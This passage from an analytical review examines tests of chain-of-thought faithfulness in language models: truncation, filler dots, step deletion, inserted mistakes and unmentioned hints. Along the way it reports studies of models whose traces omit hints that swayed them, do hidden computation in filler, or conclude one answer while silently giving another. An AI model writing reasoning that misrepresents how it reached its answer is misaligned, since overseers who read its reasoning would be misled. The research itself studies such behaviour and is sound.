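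Grading does not solve the problem if the requirement stays, because a trace with no acceptable witness is still not a cause. A researcher could drop the requirement and keep only the ranking. The trace would then be a weak cause, and even weaker when compared with a rival that has a more normal witness. Some evidence suggests that people judge causes comparatively. When Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated the pens experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the assistant's score rose to 3.53, although the assistant's action was as permissible as before.

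Another option is to keep the requirement and find a more normal witness. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a dam that holds during unusually heavy rain and saves a town from flooding. Dams typically hold, so the dam's holding would seem not to be a cause. They suggest that what is typical can depend on conditions, and that a dam breaking under such rain would not be atypical. Likewise, if the question in a corruption test is very hard, a mistake might be no less typical than a correct step. The correct trace would then be a cause, but only for such questions and only on the statistical reading.

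Another way is to change something else along with the cause. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom treats his patient Billy, who recovers. A world in which the doctor neglected his own patient would be less normal than the actual one. But a world in which Billy was not a patient of any of these doctors, and none of them treated him, would be more normal than the actual one. That world serves as the witness, so the treatment counts as a cause of the recovery.

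In the Huhulian example, the question can play the same role as Billy's assignment to a doctor. Suppose the question gave 52% instead of 24%, and the model correctly worked out 15.6%. This world is as normal as the actual one and the answer is different, so it satisfies AC2(a). AC2(b) then requires that the original trace still lead to 7.2% when it follows the altered question. If it does, the original trace is a cause and has a normal witness. A researcher could test this by pasting a trace written for one question under another. The four standard corruptions don't test it because they all leave the question unchanged.

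### Weighting alternatives instead of excluding them

A less drastic approach is to give abnormal alternatives less weight. *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) proposes that people judge causes by imagining alternatives at random, with the more normal ones coming to mind more often. Normality here can be statistical or prescriptive. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) develops this idea into a measure of causal strength. The measure fits three effects of normality from earlier experiments. It also predicted a new effect, "abnormal deflation", in which abnormality makes something seem less of a cause. Two further studies found this effect.

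A simplified calculation, which is not their formula, shows what weighting could do in a corruption test. Take the four invented effects from the Huhulian example, whose plain average was about 0.33. Suppose that the statistical weights are 0.09 for no trace, 0.01 for filler, 0.30 for a mistake and 0.60 for a paraphrase:

(0.09 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 0.40) + (0.30 × 0.85) + (0.60 × 0.01) ≈ 0.27

Prescriptive weights, in the same order, might be 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60:

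(0.30 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.40) + (0.05 × 0.85) + (0.60 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

The model's behaviour is the same in both lines. Most of the difference comes from the mistake, whose weight falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

Weighting also deals with a weakness of the plain average, which fell when the researcher added more paraphrases to the list. If paraphrases as a group have a weight of 0.60, extra paraphrases with the same effect share that weight and leave the average unchanged. Every alternative with a positive weight still counts, so a normal trace can have a causal strength above zero. But the result depends on the weights, which someone has to justify. Icard and colleagues were explaining how people make causal judgments, and their account is not evidence that a faithfulness score should use the same weights.

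### Do causal models need defaults?

In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argue that causal models work better without defaults. Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* divides their case into three objections.

One view is that defaults are unnecessary. Blanchard and Schaffer hold that a good causal model contains only possibilities we are willing to take seriously. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that the Queen will arrive with a watering can, so she should not be in the model, and there is nothing left for a normality ordering to explain.

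They also object that normality is unclear because it combines standards that can conflict. In their view, defaults "come close to a free parameter" that lets theorists get whatever result they want. The two weighted averages above give this worry some support, since a researcher could change the average from 0.08 to 0.27 just by choosing a different sense of "normal".

Their remaining objection is that people may have a concept of causation that does not involve norms but apply it in a biased way. Participants in the pens experiment, for example, may have blamed Professor Smith because they disapproved of him. The ratings alone do not show whether norms are part of the concept or distort its use.

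Fischer replies that deciding which possibilities are serious already involves judgments about normality. Someone who oddly believes that the Queen is responsible for the flowers would include her in the model and leave out the gardener. The belief would then affect the whole model, when it could have affected only the ranking. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, similarly argues that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, which suggests that we must still choose alternatives even if we leave out defaults. Newer theories also use defaults. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, bases the rules for tracing a cause to its effects on a distinction between default states and departures from them.

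Fischer grants that Blanchard and Schaffer can handle cases in which two situations seem to have the same causal structure but people judge them differently. But he defends defaults as a way to help people who disagree about a cause find out whether they disagree about the facts or about norms. His example is the dispute over whether sea rescue missions caused an increase in migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean between 2015 and 2016.

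That purpose suits corruption tests well. The model's answer after each replacement text is an experimental result and belongs in the equations, while the judgment of how much that result should count belongs in the ranking. A researcher who left filler out of the causal model because no language model would write it would discard an observation. The filler was actually in the input, whereas the Queen never used her watering can. Keeping filler in the causal model with a low rank preserves the result and leaves its importance open to argument. Halpern and Hitchcock expect such arguments to need reasons. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) compares the modeller to a lawyer who claims that faulty brakes caused an accident and has to justify the model behind the claim.

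## Truncation and filler tokens: two ways to take the reasoning away

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on the trace is to remove the trace. Truncation leaves only the opening of the trace, or nothing. This also reduces computation, because the model processes fewer tokens before answering. Replacing the trace with filler tokens removes its content while preserving its length.

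### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning trace off at every sentence boundary, starting with an empty trace, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did after the full trace. They reasoned that if further sentences no longer change the answer, the model probably wrote them after the answer was already settled.

The Huhulian trace has four sentences: one for each of the two figures, one for the multiplication and one for the choice of (D). With the first three sentences, the model only has to match 7.2% to an option. With the first two, it has both figures but not their product. A model that can multiply 0.24 by 0.3 without writing anything down will still answer (D), and it could do the same with no trace, since the question contains both figures.

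Lanham and colleagues summarised each task in one number, the area over the curve (AOC). They plotted the share of unchanged answers against the share of the trace that remained, and the AOC is the area between this curve and a line at 100%. It is 0 if no cut ever changes an answer, and a higher value means that answers depend more on the trace. Traces of different lengths have separate curves, so a task's AOC is an average across lengths, weighted by how common each length is.

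Two invented tasks with four-sentence traces show what the number leaves out:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, answers unchanged | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task B, answers unchanged | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

If straight lines join the points, the areas are

Task A: 0.25 × (1.00/2 + 0.50 + 0 + 0 + 0/2) = 0.25

Task B: 0.25 × (0.50/2 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0/2) = 0.25

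Tasks A and B have the same AOC, even though nothing after the second sentence affects the answer in task A, while a quarter of the answers in task B depend on the last sentence. The AOC is the same because it averages over the contrast class, which is all the shortened versions of a trace. A researcher who wants to know which part of the reasoning mattered has to look at the curve itself.

These are the results for the eight tasks in 2023:

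| Task | Content | AOC | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
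| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | Easier grade-school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the three science tasks at the bottom, including the trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the match with the original answer stayed low until the last two sentences. The Huhulian trace would fit that pattern, since its multiplication comes in the third of four sentences.

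The AOC had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, although the trace raised accuracy there by only one point. On HellaSwag the trace lowered accuracy, yet the AOC was higher than on four tasks where the trace helped. Lanham and colleagues conclude that a trace may be faithful even when it does not improve performance.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe one assistant that got fewer than half of the AQuA questions right. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, report 88.6% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, on a sample of 100 questions from the same task. A model that is better at a task may also depend less on its trace, and Lanham and colleagues found evidence of this by comparing models of different sizes.

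For that comparison they used only the most extreme cut, which removes the whole trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model. When the models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, the trace changed the answer less often for larger models and easier sums. They took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

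The contrastive account supports the narrower claim that having the trace rather than no trace made less difference to the larger models. A larger model can often reach the same answer without a trace, but it might still follow the trace when it has one, as the invented model in the earlier table did.

A cut can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the missing reasoning. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) warn that truncation can leave incomplete or nonsensical sentences that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the text the model learned from. The probability of the answer may then fall because the input is strange. They suggest this is one reason the test performed very differently on two models when they checked it against models with edited knowledge.

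The risk depends on where the researcher cuts. Zaman and Srivastava remove a third of the explanation, and their explanations are often a single sentence. For example, "Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece" loses its last four words and ends at "as Athens is". Lanham and colleagues cut only between sentences, so their shortened traces remain grammatical. Even so, a trace that stops after one sentence of a calculation is unusual input for a model just before a request for the answer.

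### Deleting one step

A cut removes everything after a certain point, so it never removes an early sentence while keeping the later ones. Deleting a single step does. Shen and colleagues treat the two as separate tests in FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of more than 1,000 traces from four models that two experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, print the formula for the benchmark's step-removal score. For a trace r with T steps and final answer a, it is

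S = (1/T) × Σᵢ | P(a | q, r) − P(a | q, r without step i) |

The researcher deletes one step, records how much the probability of the answer changes, puts the step back and moves on to the next. The score is the average absolute change, so a deletion that makes the answer more likely counts as dependence just as much as one that makes it less likely.

Suppose the full Huhulian trace gives (D) a probability of 0.95, and deleting each of the four sentences in turn gives 0.95, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.90. The score is

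S = (0 + 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.04

Yet cutting the same trace after its first sentence might lower the probability to 0.60, an effect of 0.35. The two results are compatible because the 24% figure appears in both the second sentence and the third, which describes the calculation as "24% of 30%". If the researcher deletes only one of these sentences, the model can still read the figure in the other, but the cut removes both.

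The third sentence is a backup, like the second assassin in the earlier example. Deleting the second sentence therefore makes almost no difference, but that does not show that the model did not use it. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, a researcher could look for hidden dependence by holding the backup fixed in a state where it does not help. Here, that would mean removing the figure from the third sentence and then testing the second. The standard score does not include this test because researchers compute it by deleting only one step at a time.

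Averaging also gives a lower score to a model that writes more routine steps around its key calculation, even if the answer depends on that calculation just as much. If one step has an effect of 0.80 and the others have none, the score is 0.20 for a trace of four steps and 0.04 for a trace of twenty.

Deleting a sentence can also damage the text around it. The second Huhulian sentence begins "Of those 30%", which refers to nothing in the trace if the first sentence is missing. Truncation leaves the remaining sentences in their original context, so the two tests disturb the model in different places.

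Shen and colleagues compared both tests with the expert labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a test catches most of the unfaithful traces without wrongly flagging many others. Early answering, their name for truncation, did better in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and removing steps did better in the other 5. Some gaps were large. On algebra traces from GPT-4o-mini, removing steps scored 44.4 and early answering scored 10.7, about the same as random guessing. On biomedical traces from Qwen2.5-7B, removing steps scored 20.0 and early answering scored 48.0. A trace's result when a researcher removes steps is therefore a poor guide to its result when the researcher cuts it short.

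Shen and colleagues argue that these tests are informative only when the edit changes a step that causally affects the answer. This fits their better results for some edits in mathematics, where each step usually depends on the one before. In knowledge questions, an edit often changes a peripheral remark and the answer stays the same.

When Angdembay and colleagues checked the step-removal score against the same human labels, using 633 traces from two open models, it did worse than chance. A useful score should usually be higher for a faithful trace than for an unfaithful one, but this one was higher only about 35% of the time, against 50% for chance (an AUROC of 0.349). The problem was worst among traces with correct answers, where those the experts considered faithful averaged 0.230 and those they considered post-hoc averaged 0.405. Among traces with incorrect answers, the score was no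 better or worse than chance.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved a problem itself can work out a missing step again, so deleting the step has little effect on its answer. If the model built its reasoning around an answer it could not have reached alone, it cannot recover the step, and the answer changes. If this is right, the score measures how much the answer depends on the particular text. A low score may mean that the model could replace the step, even if it used the step when it was there.

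But the human labels may also be wrong. The experts judged each trace by reading it, and Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging faithfulness by inspection. Angdembay and colleagues ran another check without annotators. They took problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces for problems the model had solved unaided. The score again ranked the two groups in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

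The comparison traces came from problems the model could already solve, so deletions should matter less there, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge. The result supports their explanation that the score tracks whether the model can recover the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the score is wrong about faithfulness in general.

### Replacing the trace with dots

Unlike truncation, filler tokens can separate the reasoning in a trace from the extra computation that the trace allows. This matters because a model could use the extra tokens for useful computation that the words do not reveal. The trace would then help the model but still misrepresent how the model got its answer.

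Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the trace with filler tokens, each made up of a space and three dots. For each question, they started with no filler and added five tokens at a time, up to the length of the longest of the 100 traces they had sampled. If extra computation explained the benefit of a trace, accuracy should have risen as the filler got longer, but it did not rise on any task. It fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, and they suggest that long filler sequences may be out of distribution for the model.

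That suggestion complicates the main result. Suppose extra tokens raise accuracy by three points and the strangeness of the dots lowers it by three. The experiment would show no gain, even though the model was doing useful hidden work. Testing many lengths makes this less likely, because the two effects would have to cancel at every length. But it cannot rule out that the model does hidden work only when the tokens are ordinary words. Lanham and colleagues' conclusion is safest as a claim about dots, namely that this model did not use the extra computation the dots allowed.

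Filler also matches a trace only in the number of tokens. In a standard language model, each token passes through the same fixed number of layers, and the computation for later tokens can use the results for earlier ones. When the model writes "7.2%", it turns the result of one pass into an input for the next, so a long calculation can proceed in stages. Filler dots are the same whatever the model has just computed, so they give it more room to compute in parallel, but it cannot use them to store a result in the text and build on it.

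Some problems need only the extra parallel computation that filler tokens allow. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to solve two hard algorithmic tasks with dots in place of a chain of thought. The same kind of model could not solve these tasks when it had to answer immediately. Learning to use the dots was difficult, though, and required specific, dense supervision. The experiments show that transformers can learn to use filler tokens, but not that they will learn to do so from ordinary text.

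For a model with this ability, filler would be a poor substitute for the absence of reasoning. If the right answer has a probability of 0.95 with the trace, 0.80 with filler and 0.50 with nothing, the trace adds 0.15 compared with filler and 0.45 compared with nothing. A researcher who reported only the smaller figure would miss that the model had used the dots to gain the other 0.30. Filler can also make the trace's contribution look too large, as in the earlier table, where the dots themselves lowered the probability of the right answer.

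A researcher can check for both problems by adding an empty trace as a third condition. This check is necessary for each new model because Lanham and colleagues, who found no gain, tested only one assistant, from 2023.

### How many dots?

Later researchers have used filler in ways that change what it keeps constant:

| Source | Replacement for the trace | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | A run of "..." tokens | From zero to the longest sampled trace |
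| Zaman and Srivastava | One "..." for each character | Longer than the original text |
| *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* | A single "..." | Almost none |

The sentence about Paris and Athens has 57 characters, so replacing each one, including spaces, with "..." would produce 171 dots. That string would be long and very unusual, while an ellipsis on its own is common in ordinary writing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a single "..." on the ground that filler without repetition produces more reliable measurements.

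Unlike the filler used in 2023, a single ellipsis removes the content and nearly all the extra computation together, so it can't separate the two. In effect, it truncates the reasoning to nothing. If the answer changes, the researcher learns only that it depended on something in the trace, which might have been the content or the extra computation.

### A single ellipsis and an unmentioned hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies this test to traces that had already failed another faithfulness test. The other test adds a hint to the question, and the hint points to an answer the model did not originally choose. A trace counts as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer and the trace does not mention the hint's influence.

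The paper uses three hints. "Professor" is a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and "Metadata" puts the answer in machine-readable tags. "Black Squares" marks the right option with black squares in some worked examples, then marks the suggested option in the real question the same way. For the three smaller models, roughly 80% or more of the traces counted as unfaithful under the hint test in every combination of task and hint.

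The researchers then left the hint in the question and replaced each of these traces with "...", counting a trace as faithful if the model abandoned the hinted answer. On OpenBookQA, the counts for four of the models were:

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 34 of 233 (15%) | 39 of 484 (8%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 of 54 (30%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |
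| Llama-3.3-70B | 15 of 120 (13%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 31 of 55 (56%) | 36 of 146 (25%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |

Results also varied by task. With Black Squares, Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer for 58 of 95 traces on ARC Easy but only 23 of 78 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. A fifth model, Llama-3-8B, often wrote nothing after a hint. With the Metadata hint on ARC Easy, only 109 of its 1,123 traces contained any reasoning to replace.

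So the same trace can be unfaithful on the hint test and faithful on the filler test. The verdicts do not contradict each other, because they rest on different comparisons. The paper does not use the language of contrastive causation, but its results fit the following two claims:

- The hint rather than no hint caused the model to give the hinted answer, and the trace does not mention the hint.
- The trace rather than "..." caused the model to give the hinted answer, with the hint present both times.

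Both can be true of one trace. In the earlier example of the professor who guessed 24%, the hint test detects that the trace doesn't mention the professor, and the filler test detects that the model used the trace's argument for 24%.

This reading would also explain the differences between hints. The Metadata hint states the answer and remains in the question after the trace is removed. Llama-3.3-70B kept the hinted answer in 470 of 471 cases, so it could evidently read the answer from the question. Black Squares is a pattern the model has to notice and interpret, and the trace may help it do that. The filler result therefore depends on how easily the model can get the answer from the question. It cannot show whether the model also used its trace when both were available.

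Before the filler test, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint. When they checked its judgments against 100 of their own annotations, it had found only 31% of the traces that did, so some traces in the table may have been wrongly labelled unfaithful. They repeated the analysis with only traces that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

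The paper's counts also make it possible to compare a single ellipsis with no trace at all. For another test, the researchers needed traces for which the model gave the same answer with the trace and without it, and they report how many qualified. Subtracting these from the total gives the number of answers that changed when the trace was missing. For gemma-3-4b-it on ARC Easy, the results are:

| Hint | Traces | Answer changed with no trace | Answer changed with "..." |
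|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,181 | 470 (40%) | 531 (45%) |
| Metadata | 2,272 | 723 (32%) | 427 (19%) |

With the Professor hint, the ellipsis changed slightly more answers than an empty space did, but with Metadata it changed far fewer. Other differences in wording between the two prompts may explain part of the gap, but the model had no reasoning to read in either condition. A researcher could report that either 19% or 32% of the answers depended on the trace.

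The test that required matching answers removes the reasoning from the model instead of the input. The researchers adjust the model's parameters to make it less likely to produce a particular reasoning step, then give it the question without a reasoning trace. They count the trace as faithful if targeting any one of its steps changes the answer. With the Professor hint on OpenBookQA, 32 of 34 traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed.

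All 34 of these traces would fail an empty-trace test, because the researchers selected cases where the model gave the same answer with and without the trace. The two results are compatible if the model relies on the same stored knowledge when it writes the step and when it answers directly. Weakening that knowledge would then change the answer even though deleting the written step does not. This suggests that a trace can describe what a model relies on even when the answer does not depend on its text, as in the earlier case of a model that recalls a fact and then reports it. The inference assumes that the adjustment removed only the intended knowledge, which the researchers checked by measuring how many answers to other questions stayed the same.

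The paper uses these results to argue that a trace that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In support, the researchers sampled 128 traces per question and estimated how often at least one trace in a group would mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b-it with the Professor hint, the average was close to 90% in groups of 16. With Metadata and Black Squares, larger groups made little difference for the smaller models, so incompleteness explains the Professor results better than the others. Also, a person who reads only one trace won't see a hint that the model would mention only in other samples.

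Part of this disagreement is about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues include completeness among their conditions for faithfulness, so a trace that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by definition. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* treats completeness and faithfulness as separate properties. Whichever definition is used, the experiments found that the hint affected the answer, that the trace did not mention it, and that in many cases the answer changed when three dots replaced the trace.

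The paper also replaces the trace without using dots or cuts. For each question, the researchers have the trace r that the model wrote without the hint and the trace r_h that it wrote with the hint. Let q be the plain question, q_h the question with the hint, and a_h the hinted answer. They calculate two effects and average each over many questions:

Direct effect of the hint = P(a_h | q_h, r) − P(a_h | q, r)

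Indirect effect through the trace = P(a_h | q, r_h) − P(a_h | q, r)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the question and keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the plain question and replacing the original trace with the one produced with the hint, so the model cannot copy the answer from the hint itself. With the Professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three smaller models on all three tasks, even though these traces did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with Metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with Black Squares, which agrees with the filler results.

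Qwen-3-32B was an exception because its indirect effect with Metadata was negative, meaning that the trace it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. A filler test that counts only changed answers could not have revealed this, because it records only whether the model abandons the hinted answer. The swap also largely avoids the problem of strange input, since the model wrote both traces itself for nearly the same question.

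## Inserted mistakes

Truncation and filler remove the reasoning, while inserting a mistake lets the researcher check whether the answer follows the trace even when the trace is wrong.

Lanham and colleagues used a second language model to write the mistakes. Unlike the assistant, this model had not been trained on human feedback. They gave it three worked examples, the question and one sentence from the trace, and asked for a new version of the sentence with at least one mistake. The assistant then regenerated the rest of its trace, starting after the false sentence. They did this for each sentence position.

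The worked examples contain several kinds of mistake. One turns "If 1 bat = Rs 54, then 2 bats = Rs 108" into "If 1 bat = Rs 45, then 2 bats = Rs 80", which misstates the price in the question and doubles it incorrectly. Another describes pro bono work as legally required. A model could catch the wrong price by rereading the question and the wrong total by redoing the arithmetic, but it could catch the mistake about pro bono work only if it knew what "pro bono" means.

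In the Huhulian example, the assistant calculated with the false 20%, although the correct figure was still in the question. If it had then picked 7.2%, the option nearest to its result of 6%, its answer would not have changed, and the test would have counted the trace as ignored.

### Mistakes compared with truncation

On every task, inserted mistakes gave a higher AOC than truncation:

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Difference |
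|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The higher scores for inserted mistakes are weak evidence that a wrong trace affects this assistant more than a missing one does, because the two tests differ in other ways. After a cut the assistant answers at once, while after a mistake it writes new text, which can change the answer by chance. A truncation curve also ends at the full trace, where the answer is unchanged by definition. A mistake curve has no such point, because even a mistake in the last sentence alters the trace.

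The tasks are in the same order in both columns, except that MMLU and HellaSwag swap places. Whatever makes answers on AQuA easy to change is therefore not specific to missing text or to false text. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the assistant relies more on its trace when it cannot do the task without one. Its answers on hard tasks may also be unstable, so that almost any disturbance might change them. The similar order helps show which tasks have answers that are easy to change, at least for this assistant, but it doesn't show that reliance on the trace is the cause.

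### The missing control

To find out how much of the effect comes from the mistake itself, a researcher needs a control in which the assistant regenerates the rest of the trace without a mistake. For a mistake in sentence i, the comparison would be:

Effect = P(same answer | original sentences up to i, rest regenerated) − P(same answer | mistake in sentence i, rest regenerated)

If the answer stays the same 90% of the time in the control and 75% of the time after a mistake, the mistake accounts for a 15-percentage-point increase in changed answers. Without subtracting the control, the figure would be 25%.

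Lanham and colleagues report no such control for inserted mistakes. The closest is the baseline for their paraphrase test, which uses independently sampled traces. That baseline would be roughly right for a mistake in the first sentence, but it would overstate the chance variation for later mistakes, because most of the trace is already fixed by then.

The control matters most where the scores are low. If regeneration alone changed 5% of answers on ARC Easy, it would explain most of the 0.07 score. It could also explain some of the gap between the two columns, since the truncation test involves no regeneration.

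The results are also uncertain because some of the edits may not have been plausible mistakes. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% were, so up to a fifth were something else, such as a sentence that was still true or one that made no sense. Suppose the edits changed 40% of the answers on some task, and 20% of the edits were not plausible mistakes. The rate for the plausible mistakes could then be anywhere from (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 25%, if the other edits always changed the answer, to 0.40 / 0.80 = 50%, if they never did. In philosophical terms, which Lanham and colleagues do not use, the contrast class is mixed, and by Northcott's condition a claim about the whole class may have no definite truth value.

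### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

If the answer does not change, the model may have ignored the false sentence, corrected the error, or used the error and happened to reach the same option.

Imagine two models that each keep their answer in 70 out of 100 traces with an inserted mistake. In those 70 cases, one ignores the trace, while the other corrects the mistake (for example, "that should be 24%, not 20%") and continues correctly. Both get the same score, although the second model could not have written its corrections without using the trace.

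The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes at three randomly chosen steps of each trace. The final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with an ordinary chain of thought, and for 28.7% when the model broke the question into subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. It changed for 33.6% when the model answered each subquestion in a separate context. They take this as evidence that the model relies more on reasoning made up of subquestions. But a model that answers a subquestion separately cannot check a false statement against the original question, so some of the increase may occur because the model has fewer chances to repair the error.

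### How often models recover

Later experiments measured recovery directly, mostly on maths problems with known answers. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping an operator, and the original model continued from the altered text. In a second condition, every model continued from the same altered openings, written by a different model.

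These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, for six of the models:

| Model | No error | Error in own opening | Error in borrowed opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
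| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, trained to write long traces in which they often check their own work. R1 lost only about 7 points after an error in its own opening, while the smallest models lost nearly 80. Command R7B solves 88% of these problems from scratch, and it should have solved about as many if it had ignored the altered opening. It scored 10.8%, which shows that it followed the error most of the time.

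The ambiguity is therefore greatest for models that recover well. An insertion test that counts changed answers would give R1 a low score, which alone would not show whether R1 had ignored the error or corrected it. The text a model writes after the error can help distinguish the two. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B calculated overtime pay with a false rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then wrote that the problem gives a rate of 1.2 and started the calculation again. The test would count that answer as unchanged, although the model had clearly read the false figure.

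QwQ recovered from 66.4% of errors in its own openings but only 24.0% in borrowed ones. Silver and colleagues suggest that it checks its work only when the opening is in its usual style. QwQ could therefore appear much more dependent on the trace when researchers use another model's traces instead of its own. The experiment has no exact control, because the "no error" column comes from fresh solutions instead of continuations of unedited openings. Still, chance variation is unlikely to explain drops of 50 points or more.

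### Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer

Reasoning models usually write a trace and then a separate response, which can contain its own worked solution. The assistant in the 2023 tests had to choose an option immediately after the trace, so it had no such response in which to fix an error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the trace and the response separately. They began the trace with a partial solution, written by GPT-5, that ended in an arithmetic error. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, here called R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B.

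In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted error was 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from there to 10 eggs and ended its trace with $20. In its response, it added 3 and 4 again, got 7, and correctly answered $18 without mentioning the mistake.

On GSM8K with an inserted error, the three R1 models gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it in the trace in 42.7% of cases and only in the response in another 20.1%. Without an inserted error, wrong traces with right answers made up at most 1.9% of cases for each of the four models.

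For the R1 models, the result of an insertion test depends heavily on whether the researcher scores the trace's conclusion or the final answer, because the error usually changed the conclusion but not the answer. In the duck example, the trace ends at $20 but the model answered $18, so the trace misrepresents how the model got its answer. A low dependence score would be correct for that trace, even though the model may have processed the error before recalculating.

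Phan and colleagues think the models detect the error internally. They considered the alternative that the models ignore the trace and solve the problem again in the response, and they tested it by changing the setup. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems with a wrong trace and a right answer:

| Model | Standard | Trace ends at the error | Question hidden | Response must begin "Based on my thinking above" |
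|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

With the question hidden, the models had only the faulty trace to work from, and the R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. They can therefore find the right answer by reading a faulty trace, but they may not do so when the question is available, because starting again might then be easier. The drop in the last column, where the prompt encouraged the models to rely on the trace, suggests that some recoveries do come from starting again.

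Qwen3-4B answered correctly about 80% of the time when its trace stopped at the error and about 63% of the time when the trace continued, so writing more after a mistake often made its final answer worse.

The models' internal activations provide more support for the idea that they detect errors. Phan and colleagues compared activations in the response after a correct trace with those after a faulty trace from which the model recovered. Adding the average difference to Qwen3-4B's activations while it worked on problems with inserted errors raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding the difference also made the models better at finding errors in other solutions, which would be surprising if it only encouraged them to ignore the trace.

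### When models do not recover

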